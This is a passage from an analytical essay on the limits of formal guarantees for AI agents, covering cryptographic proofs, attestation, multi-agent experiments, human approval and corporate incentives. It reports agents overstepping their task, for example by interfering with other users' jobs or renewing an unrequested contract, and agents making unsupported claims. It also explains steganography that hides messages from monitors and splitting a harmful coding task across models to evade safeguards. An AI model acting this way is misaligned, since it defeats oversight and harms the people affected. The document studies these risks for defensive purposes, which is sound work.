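The second agent can still cheat without opening the first agent's box. It divides C by g to get gᵐ⁻¹ × hᶻ and submits that as its own commitment. When the first agent opens its bid by revealing m and z, the second reveals m − 1 and z and wins by £1. The scheme's proofs are correct, but they cover only one commitment at a time.

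Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, gives a definition that rules out such attacks. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which an incorruptible third party does the work, here by holding the sealed bids until the deadline. For every efficient attacker on the real protocol, there must be a simulated attacker on the ideal version such that no efficient *environment* can tell the two situations apart:

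**| Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real case] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal case] | is negligible.**

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely quickly as the cryptographic keys get longer. The environment stands for everything else going on, including users, other auctions and other agents. Because the definition covers every efficient environment, the protocol stays secure inside any larger system, and engineers can analyse that system as if it used the third party. The bidding scheme above fails this test because it lets someone turn one hidden bid into another that is £1 lower, which nobody could do with a bid in a locked box.

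The definition allows the other party to be malicious, as long as its computing power is limited. But many tasks, including commitments between two parties, also need a trusted starting point, such as a shared random string that both sides believe nobody has rigged. *New Notions of Security* removes the need for this string by changing the definition and relying on new computational assumptions.

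These guarantees cover precisely defined protocols, not negotiations in English. They also don't cover an agent's choice of bid. If a hostile email persuades an agent to bid £8 instead of £80, even the ideal third party will accept the £8 bid.

### What one agent can prove to another

Digital signatures can show which agent sent a message only if agents have their own keys. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that most companies give agents the login of a person or an existing service. As a result, when a customer's assistant asks the refund agent for help and the refund agent asks the transfer firm's agent, it may be impossible to tell who did what. If each agent had its own key, a customer could sign a statement such as "this assistant may cancel booking 4471 until Friday", and the other agents could check it.

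A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple example proves that an agent knows a secret key x, where the public key is y = gˣ:

1. The agent picks a random number k and sends t = gᵏ.
2. The other party replies with a random challenge c.
3. The agent sends s = k + cx.
4. The other party accepts if gˢ = t × yᶜ.

A small example uses g = 2 and x = 7 and keeps only remainders after dividing by 23, so y = 13. If k = 4 and c = 3, then t = 16 and s = 25. Both sides of the final check equal 8, so the other party accepts. The agent would send 3 instead of 25, because subtracting multiples of 11 from s doesn't change the result. An impostor who doesn't know x can prepare for only one value of c, so with real key sizes it has almost no chance of passing. The exchange doesn't reveal x, because anyone could create an equally convincing record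 by choosing s and c first and then calculating a t that fits.

More general methods can prove any statement that a computer can check efficiently. The travel company could publish a commitment to its ledger and prove that no booking exceeds £200 without showing anyone the bookings. As with the original refund proof, a payment left out of the ledger could still exceed the limit.

Secure hardware can provide evidence about the code on a remote machine, a process called attestation. The chip contains a secret key certified by its manufacturer. When a program starts in a protected part of the chip, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the program's code. To check the program, another agent sends a new random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number together with the fingerprint. The agent then checks the signature and the certificate and compares the fingerprint with that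 of the code it expects. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.

Attestation can connect a proof to the code running on another company's machine. If the fingerprint belongs to a refund check that has a machine-checked proof, the transfer firm has evidence that the proved code is running. An assume-guarantee contract needs this kind of evidence about the other party. The evidence depends on the manufacturer being honest and on nobody having extracted the key or bypassed the fingerprinting, as the Caliptra flaw might have allowed.

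An AI agent is harder to attest than a few lines of payment code. The fingerprint can identify the exact neural network, but nobody has proved how that network will behave. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) calls for reliable attestation of agents, but notes that even labelling their versions is difficult because agents have so many connected parts. An agent's memory may also change with each email, so a fingerprint taken in the morning won't cover what the agent reads later.

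None of these tools establishes good intent. The transfer firm's agent could sign a report that a driver arrived, prove that the report matches the firm's records and attest to which software sent it. If the firm had falsified the records to avoid compensating the customer, every check would still succeed.

### ARIA's plan for agents that make contracts

The most developed programme for such tools is ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026). It aims to let agents make contracts with one another cheaply and without a central platform. These contracts include security protocols as well as legal agreements. In one of ARIA's examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents perhaps £0.02 for polluting their street, a deal too small for anyone to negotiate by hand. In another, a lender's agent proves that it has deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision.

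ARIA divides an agent's work into four stages. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiates a shared policy with the other agents, chooses or designs a protocol that satisfies it, and reports back in a form the user can check. At first, agents might choose from a list of approved protocols, but ARIA hopes they will eventually invent their own and prove them secure.

ARIA considers secure hardware already practical, though its guarantees are weaker than cryptography's. It suggests using hardware where little is at stake and advanced cryptography where the stakes justify the extra computing. It also wants research into whether agents can verify physical facts, such as whether a sensor reading is authentic. The travel company would need a similar way to confirm that a driver arrived.

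ARIA will test the tools in an "Arena", where agents try to complete tasks without breaking their security policies. Agents will be scored separately on usefulness and security, and some entrants will compete only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA plans to offer millions of pounds in prizes, but the contests won't prove that an agent is secure. ARIA also funds theoretical work because it believes AI security still lacks the basic definitions that made proofs possible in cryptography.

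ARIA argues that work on coordination can proceed separately from work on alignment, even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This argument is reasonable when the misaligned agent belongs to someone else, since universal composability also assumes an attacker who wants to cheat. It is less convincing for the user's own agent. That agent has to turn the user's vague wishes into a policy, which is an alignment problem, and if it gets the policy wrong, it will negotiate and enforce the wrong contract.

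In the deletion example, secure hardware can show that a program erased its copy of the data, but it can't show that nobody photographed the screen beforehand. ARIA itself lists more serious risks, including the possibility that agents with cryptographic skills could conspire against people.

### Harms that break no agent's rules

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into three kinds: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate when they should compete. Each kind can occur even when every agent is doing what its owner wants.

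Petrol stations in Germany provide an example of unwanted cooperation. From 2017, many used programs that adjust prices in response to competitors and other data. A study that Hammond and colleagues describe found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. The results strongly suggest that the programs learned to keep prices high together. A rule against exchanging messages about prices wouldn't prevent this, because the programs can respond to each other's public prices. A rule against charging more than the competitive price would be better, but nobody can observe what that price would have been.

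Some interactions are easier to control. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and raised both listings for a biology textbook to about $24 million. If one program sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other sets its price 27% above, each round raises prices by about 26%, so a $50 book passes $24 million in 58 rounds. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increases.

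Agents can also divide a harmful task so that none of them has to do all of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to produce code with security holes. A strong model with safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless-looking parts to the strong model and the rest to the weak one, they succeeded 43% of the time. The strong model didn't have to do anything its rules clearly prohibited.

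Agents can provably hide messages from a monitor that reads everything they write. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write "cheap" or "affordable" next. To hide one bit of a message, it combines that bit with a random bit from a key it shares with the recipient. It then writes "cheap" if the result is 0 and "affordable" if it is 1. Each word still appears with probability one half, so nobody without the key can detect the message, however intelligent they are. More elaborate schemes extend this to whole texts.

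Models can also hide messages without special training, though less perfectly. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* therefore recommends designs that limit the harm from coordination nobody can detect. The shared ledger is one such design, because even if the refund agent and the voucher agent conspired, they couldn't pay more than £200 on a booking.

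### Experiments with groups of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and repeated each test about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient to catch 95% of the cases in the test. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents put first.

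Programs built by teams of agents missed more cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a new team will behave.

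Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a problem outside their own part, they more often ignored it or left it to others. In the sepsis task, whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. This is only a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task. But it resembles the £400 problem, because no programmer was responsible for the whole.

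Having agents review each other's work and adding a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to change any part of the program for safety reasons. Opus 4.6 still had a gap of 8 points in the news task with this remedy, and the tests covered only Anthropic's models.

The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people and compete for something scarce. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

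| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients need urgent appointments, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

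In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a group can do well overall even when individuals are treated badly. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

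One of the most effective remedies was a rule that ordinary code can enforce. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but the agent often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When they reran the Opus 5 cases that had failed, 73% honoured the request with the rule, compared with 46% without it. A monitor could provably prevent any checkout with unread messages, but only experiments can show how much this helps.

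A single coordinator is often impossible because rival companies won't give it their private information. ARIA also prefers a world of many agents to one system that sees everything. Secure multi-party computation instead lets several parties calculate a joint result, such as how to divide a computing budget, without showing each other their inputs. With a universally composable protocol, they can get the same result as if they had all given their inputs to a trusted coordinator.

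They would first have to agree on an exact rule for dividing the budget, and the protocol can't check whether their inputs are true. An agent might exaggerate the urgency of its jobs to get a larger share. Agents also make false statements without such a motive. In the group bookings, a Claude judge found that Opus 5 agents had made unsupported claims about someone in 58% of team runs.

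## Can people be brought inside a guarantee?

People write an agent's rules, approve some of its actions, use it and live with the results. A proof can assume that they behave in a certain way, for example that a manager reads each request before approving it. A proof can also show that a property holds whatever they do, which is a much stronger guarantee, but engineers can rarely get one for anything that depends on a person's judgement.

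### From what someone means to a formal rule

Suppose the travel company wants its agent to "refund cancelled flights". The airline's data feed lists each flight as scheduled, delayed, cancelled, departed or landed. Someone, or a language model like the one that drafts rules for AWS Greenlight, encodes the sentence as "status has changed":

**pay a refund on booking b only if status(b) ≠ scheduled.**

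The company meant status(b) = cancelled. A flight's status also changes when it lands, so a customer who has already flown to Rome meets the written condition. An engineer can correctly prove that the agent never breaks the written rule, even though it isn't the rule the company intended.

Even the correct formula would leave open which cancellations count. The English sentence doesn't settle whether it counts when customers cancel their own tickets, or when the airline cancels a flight but moves the customer to another one an hour later. "Only if" also captures just half of the sentence because, like the refund limit, it never requires the agent to pay. The company needs another rule for that, for example that customers get their money within 14 days when the airline cancels.

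Language models often produce well-formed rules with the wrong meaning. On a planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well-formed, but it scored only 24.8% for correct meaning. A syntax check would have accepted all the well-formed translations, even though about three in four were wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study that reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Some tools ask the user to clear up ambiguities or split a long requirement into simpler parts, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

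A newer model also made serious mistakes on a seemingly easier task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system in which people write rules about consequences, such as never deleting anything, and Claude Sonnet 5 decides which tools each rule covers. On a deliberately difficult set of tools, the model missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. If such errors were independent, an agent with ten tools that can delete things would have about a 78% chance of having at least one that the rule failed to block. Asking the user about doubtful cases reduced the miss rate only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

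Examples can reveal such errors, which a proof checker can't detect. The company could run a drafted rule on last year's refund requests and examine each case where the rule and its staff disagreed. Requests from passengers whose flights had landed would quickly expose the mistake about status. Two people could also write the rule separately, and a solver could search for a flight on which their versions differ. These methods won't catch a misreading that all the writers share.

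A rule may also leave out something its writer never considered. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. If the company's rules permit the supplier and the amount, the agent can pay for a renewal without breaking them, even though the company asked it to process invoices, not to sign new contracts. OpenAI recommends an independent approval step for new commitments. Any guarantee about those commitments then depends on the person who approves them.

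### What approval adds to a guarantee

If refunds above £200 need a manager's approval, the company can prove that none goes out without a click from the manager's account, but it can't prove that the manager read the request.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

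Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But real approvers would have to be several times more attentive than these testers before a proof could rely on them. The earlier bound on the probability of harm was e + d, where d is the chance that the model behind the proof is wrong. If approvers in that model stop every dangerous request, and an attacker can produce such a request at will, then d is about 0.86 based on these results, and the bound can't be lower than that whatever else is proved.

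People without a software background did better in Yan's study, though most of the unwanted actions there were milder. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who judged every action separately blocked 59.6% of these unwanted actions.

Participants who set rules in advance blocked unwanted actions about 20 percentage points less often. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Yan recruited part of the group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since a traveller might want a lounge pass, and we can't tell from a record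 of clicks whether someone consented or wasn't paying attention.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned its rules from past approvals could make company policy out of actions a manager approved only because they were tired.

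Even an attentive approver may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

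Companies can ask users for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The paper concludes that every commercial method of reducing prompts either widens what the system trusts or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. Formal methods can help with the sandbox. The main commercial alternative, review by a language model, often gives users little or no control, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out.

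Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Keeping the testers as well would have added very little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. The reviewer does much better than tired people, but its measured rate, like any filter's, is not a guarantee.

Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Relying on interruptions may work for code, which a developer can restore from an earlier version, but it works less well for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

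People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they have probably read them. The travel company could therefore ask its manager to review only a few refunds, and prove limits on refunds that hold even if the manager approves everything. If code caps each approved refund at £1,000 and allows ten requests a day, careless approvals can cost at most £10,000 a day. The cap on requests also stops an attacker from wearing the manager down with dozens of harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

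### Proofs that allow for human mistakes

Proofs about security protocols usually assume that people follow every step, or leave people out. In 2007 Carl Ellison proposed analysing *ceremonies* instead. *Towards a multidisciplinary framework for the design and analysis of security ceremonies* explains that a ceremony includes whatever the protocol's designers left outside it, such as conversations and what a person sees on a screen. Checking the web address then becomes a step in the model, so an analyst can find out what happens if a customer skips it. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* models layers from the computer network up to society, but concentrates on the layer between a person and a screen.

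Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, made it possible for an automatic prover called Tamarin to analyse human mistakes. They start with an *untrained* person, who may at any moment send anything they know to anyone and accept anything they receive. A rule then removes some of this behaviour:

**behaviour of a person who follows rule R = untrained behaviour that never breaks R.**

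A theorem about the untrained person covers everybody, because nobody in the model can do anything the untrained person can't. Such theorems are hard to get. For example, no protocol can keep secret anything an untrained person knows, because an attacker can ask the person for it.

Their main example is MP-Auth, a protocol for logging in from a computer that an attacker may control:

1. The person enters the server's name on the computer, and the server sends a random number through the computer to the person's phone.
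2. The phone displays the server's name, and the person types their password into the phone.
3. The phone encrypts the password so that only the real server can read it, and sends it back through the computer.

Tamarin found an attack on untrained people, who may type the password into the computer rather than the phone. It also proved that the protocol works for anyone who follows one rule, to type the password only into the phone. The server then accepts a login only if that person really took part, however many other mistakes they make. This is a stronger guarantee than a proof that covers only single mistakes from a list. But typing the password into the computer even once is enough to break the protocol, so no proof could show that it is safe against a list that includes this mistake.

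Basin and colleagues also define a model of a trained person who makes a limited number of slips, but they don't use it to analyse protocols. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* later described a way to check combinations of human threats one by one against the properties a ceremony should have.

The same method can compare ways of approving a refund. Suppose a manager enters a £300 refund on an infected laptop, the attacker changes it to £3,000, and the manager's phone shows the changed request. In this table, "secure" means the server accepts a request only if the manager sent those details.

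| How the manager confirms | Manager follows every step | Manager always compares the details but may otherwise do anything | Manager may do anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses OK on the phone | Secure | Not secure | Not secure |
| Enters a code that the phone shows beside the details | Secure | Secure | Not secure |
| Types the details into the phone, which signs them | Secure | Secure | Secure |

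The OK button fails in the middle column because a manager can press it without looking at the screen. To enter the code, a manager has to look at the screen, where the rule also requires them to compare the details.

The results assume that the phone is free of malware, that only the manager can use it, and that people never misapply a rule they know. Anthropic's experiment suggests that after a few dozen prompts, many approvers belong in the last column. Typing the details into the phone protects even those approvers, but a manager who has to type in every refund benefits much less from having an agent.

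Failures can also occur when people do everything right. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews research that uses formal methods to look for such failures. One approach combines a model of a machine with a model of its operators' tasks. A program called a model checker then searches every state of the combined model for a sequence that ends in failure. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) applies this approach to a programmable device and discusses the limitations.

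Suppose the manager's screen lists the newest refund request first. The manager reads a £250 request and decides to approve it, but a £900 request arrives just before the click and takes its place at the top. The manager approves the wrong refund without having made a mistake. A tester would find this problem only by clicking at the wrong moment, but a model checker would find it if the model allowed requests to arrive at any time. The company could then keep the list still while someone reads it. The model checker covers only the tasks and mistakes included in the model, so it would miss a manager sharing a password with a colleague if the model left that out.

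### Customers and bystanders

Customers use the agent without training, and the company can't make them learn a procedure. Basin and colleagues proved that a login with a one-time code sent to a phone is secure even for untrained people, in the sense that the login succeeds only if the person takes part. But a customer who reads the code out to a scammer has also taken part, so the theorem still holds when the scammer gets in. The property it proves doesn't depend on why the customer gave up the code.

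An agent also affects people who don't use it. A driver may lose a day's pay because a customer falsely said that he never arrived. The driver hasn't agreed to any procedure, and neither the customer's request nor the manager's approval counts as his consent. Code could prevent the company from charging the transfer firm until the driver has had 48 hours to reply, but it couldn't ensure that anybody considered his reply fairly.

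The model of Basin and colleagues does include bystanders: any number of untrained people whom the attacker may trick to reach one chosen person. But its security analysis covers only the chosen person, so an analyst who wanted to protect the driver would have to make him the chosen person and state what he is entitled to.

### Can anyone specify manipulation?

Suppose a caller who sounds like the company's chief executive persuades the manager to type a £3,000 refund into the phone. The most secure design in the table still works as proved, because the manager did send those details.

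Omohundro hopes to design social mechanisms that are not vulnerable to "manipulative interactions". He says people need to start working out now which classes of attack are relevant and what the rules should guarantee against them. The commenter on *Provably Safe AI* who had worked in cryptography asked whether any expert in formal methods thought this feasible in the near future. Cryptographers can define a forged signature exactly, but nobody has an accepted definition of a manipulated person, or a model of one that a proof could use.

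The obvious definitions don't work. Noninterference would require that a customer's choice not depend on anything the agent writes, so the agent couldn't even tell customers that the airline had cancelled their flight. A ban on false statements would be too weak, because a true statement such as "Most customers choose the £100 voucher" can mislead someone who doesn't know they could have £150 in cash.

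A more promising definition compares the customer's actual choice with an informed one:

**choice after the agent's message = choice with all the relevant facts.**

Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and nobody can observe what the customer would have chosen knowing all of them. That choice may not even be fixed, because people sometimes choose differently when the same facts are in a different order. A proof would need a model of the customer that predicts these choices, and an attacker would look for people the model describes badly.

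Rules for voting are easier to formalise than rules for conversation. In quadratic voting, casting n votes on a question costs n² credits, and an engineer can prove that the software charges exactly that. But one person pays 100 credits for ten votes, while ten people casting one vote each pay a total of 10. Anyone who can invent voters or bribe real ones can therefore get the same number of votes for far fewer credits. The software can provably enforce one account per person if the identity records are right, but an AI could still persuade ten real people with a misleading story.

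Mathematics also limits how well a voting rule can resist dishonest votes. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. They proved that if at least three options can win, such a rule either lets one voter always decide the winner or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Designers can avoid this result by using chance or by restricting which preferences voters can have, but they can't have every desirable property at once.

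Manheim, who defended the proofs about driving, argues for keeping problems that people know how to solve separate from problems that nobody has solved. The travel company can't specify "never manipulate a customer", but it can add simpler protections. Code can place a fixed statement of the customer's right to cash at the top of every voucher offer and let customers change their minds for 14 days. An engineer could prove that the agent can't remove either protection, much as they could for the refund limit. The company would have to ask customers to learn how many still accept vouchers they later regret.

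## Do company incentives need to be covered, and can they be?

An engineer can prove that the travel company's agent will never refund more than £200 on a booking. The company can still raise the limit, give the agent a payment tool that skips the check, or turn the check off, and no theorem about the agent prevents this. The argument for bringing the company inside the guarantee has three premises:

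1. Someone has to keep a guarantee's assumptions true. The refund proof needs accurate payment records and a check that no payment can avoid.
2. The company chooses what the specification says, which parts of its product the specification covers, and when to switch the monitor off.
3. Competition can reward a company for relaxing any of these.

If so, a guarantee may last only as long as the company has a reason to keep it, so a customer who relies on it needs to know about the company's incentives as well as its code. That doesn't mean anyone can prove theorems about those incentives.

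Many specialists accept that incentives matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Tegmark, Bengio and Russell, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sat on its steering committee.

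### Safety as a continuous task

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed the fullest account of how organisations lose control of a system that was once safe. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argued that managing safety is a "continuous control task". Programs, operators, managers and regulators can all be controllers, and each level supervises the one beneath. A controller acts on a picture of the process below it and corrects that picture with feedback. Accidents happen when the picture is wrong or the controller stops enforcing the limits that keep the system safe.

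One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a gearbox ran low on oil just after the reactor had received its catalyst, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The program had met its specification, and an engineer could have proved that it did.

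Leveson also describes how safety can wear away without anybody deciding to give it up. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, managers under pressure to cut costs had turned off refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. A similar leak had occurred the year before with much milder consequences. She argues that by then almost any small error could have set off the disaster, so blaming the worker who made the last one explains little.

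The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands is the closest parallel to a proof that has gone out of date. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. That finding remained true of the original catalyst, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. During a restart, the changed catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene and the reactor exploded. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the changed catalyst had already caused incidents at other Shell sites, and that Dutch inspectors mostly checked whether the company had the right documents.

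Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change, planned or not, in the assumptions behind a design. She recommends writing those assumptions down and watching for changes. A proof makes this easier because it already lists its assumptions. The travel company could set an alarm for any new payment tool, and another for any day when the bank's totals differ from the refund record. However, Leveson's evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, so it can't show how often companies let an assumption lapse without an accident. The alarms also help only if a manager acts on them.

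Dietterich warned that budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover can erode safety, and is also concerned that the people who leave may be the only ones who remember why an assumption mattered. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on studies of nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and electricity grids that avoid accidents. Their staff study near misses, treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough, and let anybody halt operations.

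Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it cannot be this reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm might cope, but an officer with a body camera in a gunfight could not. He also suggests that AI systems should monitor their own organisations for complacency and have the power to stop work. That would give authority to a system whose judgement nobody has proved sound, and managers who cut the safety budget could also remove the system. An engineer could prove that every employee's stop button works, but could not prove that the company won't fire employees for using it.

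### How rewarding speed can reduce care

Cost pressure reaches employees partly through what their company measures and rewards. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewarding one task can damage another. Their example is teachers paid according to test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because no test measures them.

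Suppose a manager at the travel company divides their effort between speed, s, and care, q. Speed means adding new features to the agent, which the company can count. Care means looking for payment tools that skip the check and comparing the refund record with the bank's, and the company can't measure how well the manager does this. The effort costs the manager

**(s² + q²)/2 + sq/2.**

The last term makes each task harder when the manager is already busy with the other. The company pays a reward of a for each unit of speed. The manager also has a fixed motive of 0.5 for each unit of care, which might be conscience or pride, and so chooses s and q to maximise

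**as + 0.5q − (s² + q²)/2 − sq/2.**

At the best choice, a little more of either task costs exactly what it brings in, so s + q/2 = a and q + s/2 = 0.5. For rewards between 0.25 and 1, the solution is

**s = (4a − 1)/3 and q = (2 − 2a)/3.**

| Reward for speed (a) | Speed (s) | Care (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The manager values care equally in the first and last rows, but by the last row speed is so profitable that no effort goes into care.

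Competition can move a company down this table. Let v be the value of a unit of speed to the company, and suppose that a lack of care costs the company nothing. The reward that maximizes the combined payoff of the company and the manager is then a = v. If a rival starts adding features faster and customers begin to leave, v might rise from 0.5 to 1. The company raises the reward to match, and care falls from 0.33 to 0 without anyone deciding to be careless.

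Now suppose that each unit of care saves the company h, perhaps in damages it would otherwise pay. The best reward becomes

**a = v − h/2,**

which is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula with no error in measuring speed. With v = 1 and h = 1, the company should halve the reward to 0.5, which brings care back to 0.33. The company can't pay for care directly, so it encourages care by paying less for speed. In a related model of a building contractor, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus at all. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus.

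These results depend on numbers that a real company doesn't know. If the manager's motive for care is 0.3 instead of 0.5, a reward of 0.5 produces care of only 0.07. Staff turnover could cause this drop even if the pay scheme stayed the same. The model also assumes that the manager weighs costs and rewards exactly as in the equation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that a more robust remedy is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The company could reward one manager for speed and pay another a fixed salary to keep the guarantee's assumptions true, with authority to stop a release. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that the most reliable remedy in teams of AI agents included giving one agent authority over safety. But whoever sets the safety manager's budget may still have a bonus for speed.

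### What contracts leave out

A large customer could try to solve this by requiring care in its contract with the travel company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why this never fully works. An ideal contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting and enforcement cost money, and courts can't verify some facts. A party may also keep quiet about a gap that favours it. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

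Suppose the contract requires the travel company to "keep the payment monitor running". The company could comply but still raise the monitor's limit to £2 million. The customer could forbid that in the next contract, but the company might then pay refunds as vouchers through another tool. A machine-checked proof that the company had kept to the contract would be correct but useless to the customer.

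People cope with such gaps because courts and customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, because she expects that breaking it would lead to a fine, a lost job or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the AI's own reward.

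The same reasoning applies to the company that runs an agent. A judge can decide that a £2 million limit defeats the purpose of the contract. A proof checker cannot do this unless someone has formalised the purpose. But the judge usually decides after the payment has gone through, whereas a monitor can block it.

No contract covers every situation, so it also matters who has the right to decide in those it doesn't cover. Economists have shown that two parties earn the most together if this right goes to the one whose decisions outside the contract affect their profits more. That may be a poor rule for deciding who controls a safety monitor, because it is based only on the two parties' profits and leaves out the driver who loses a day's pay because of a false complaint. A regulator might prefer to give an outside body a veto over switching the monitor off.

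### What AI companies have done

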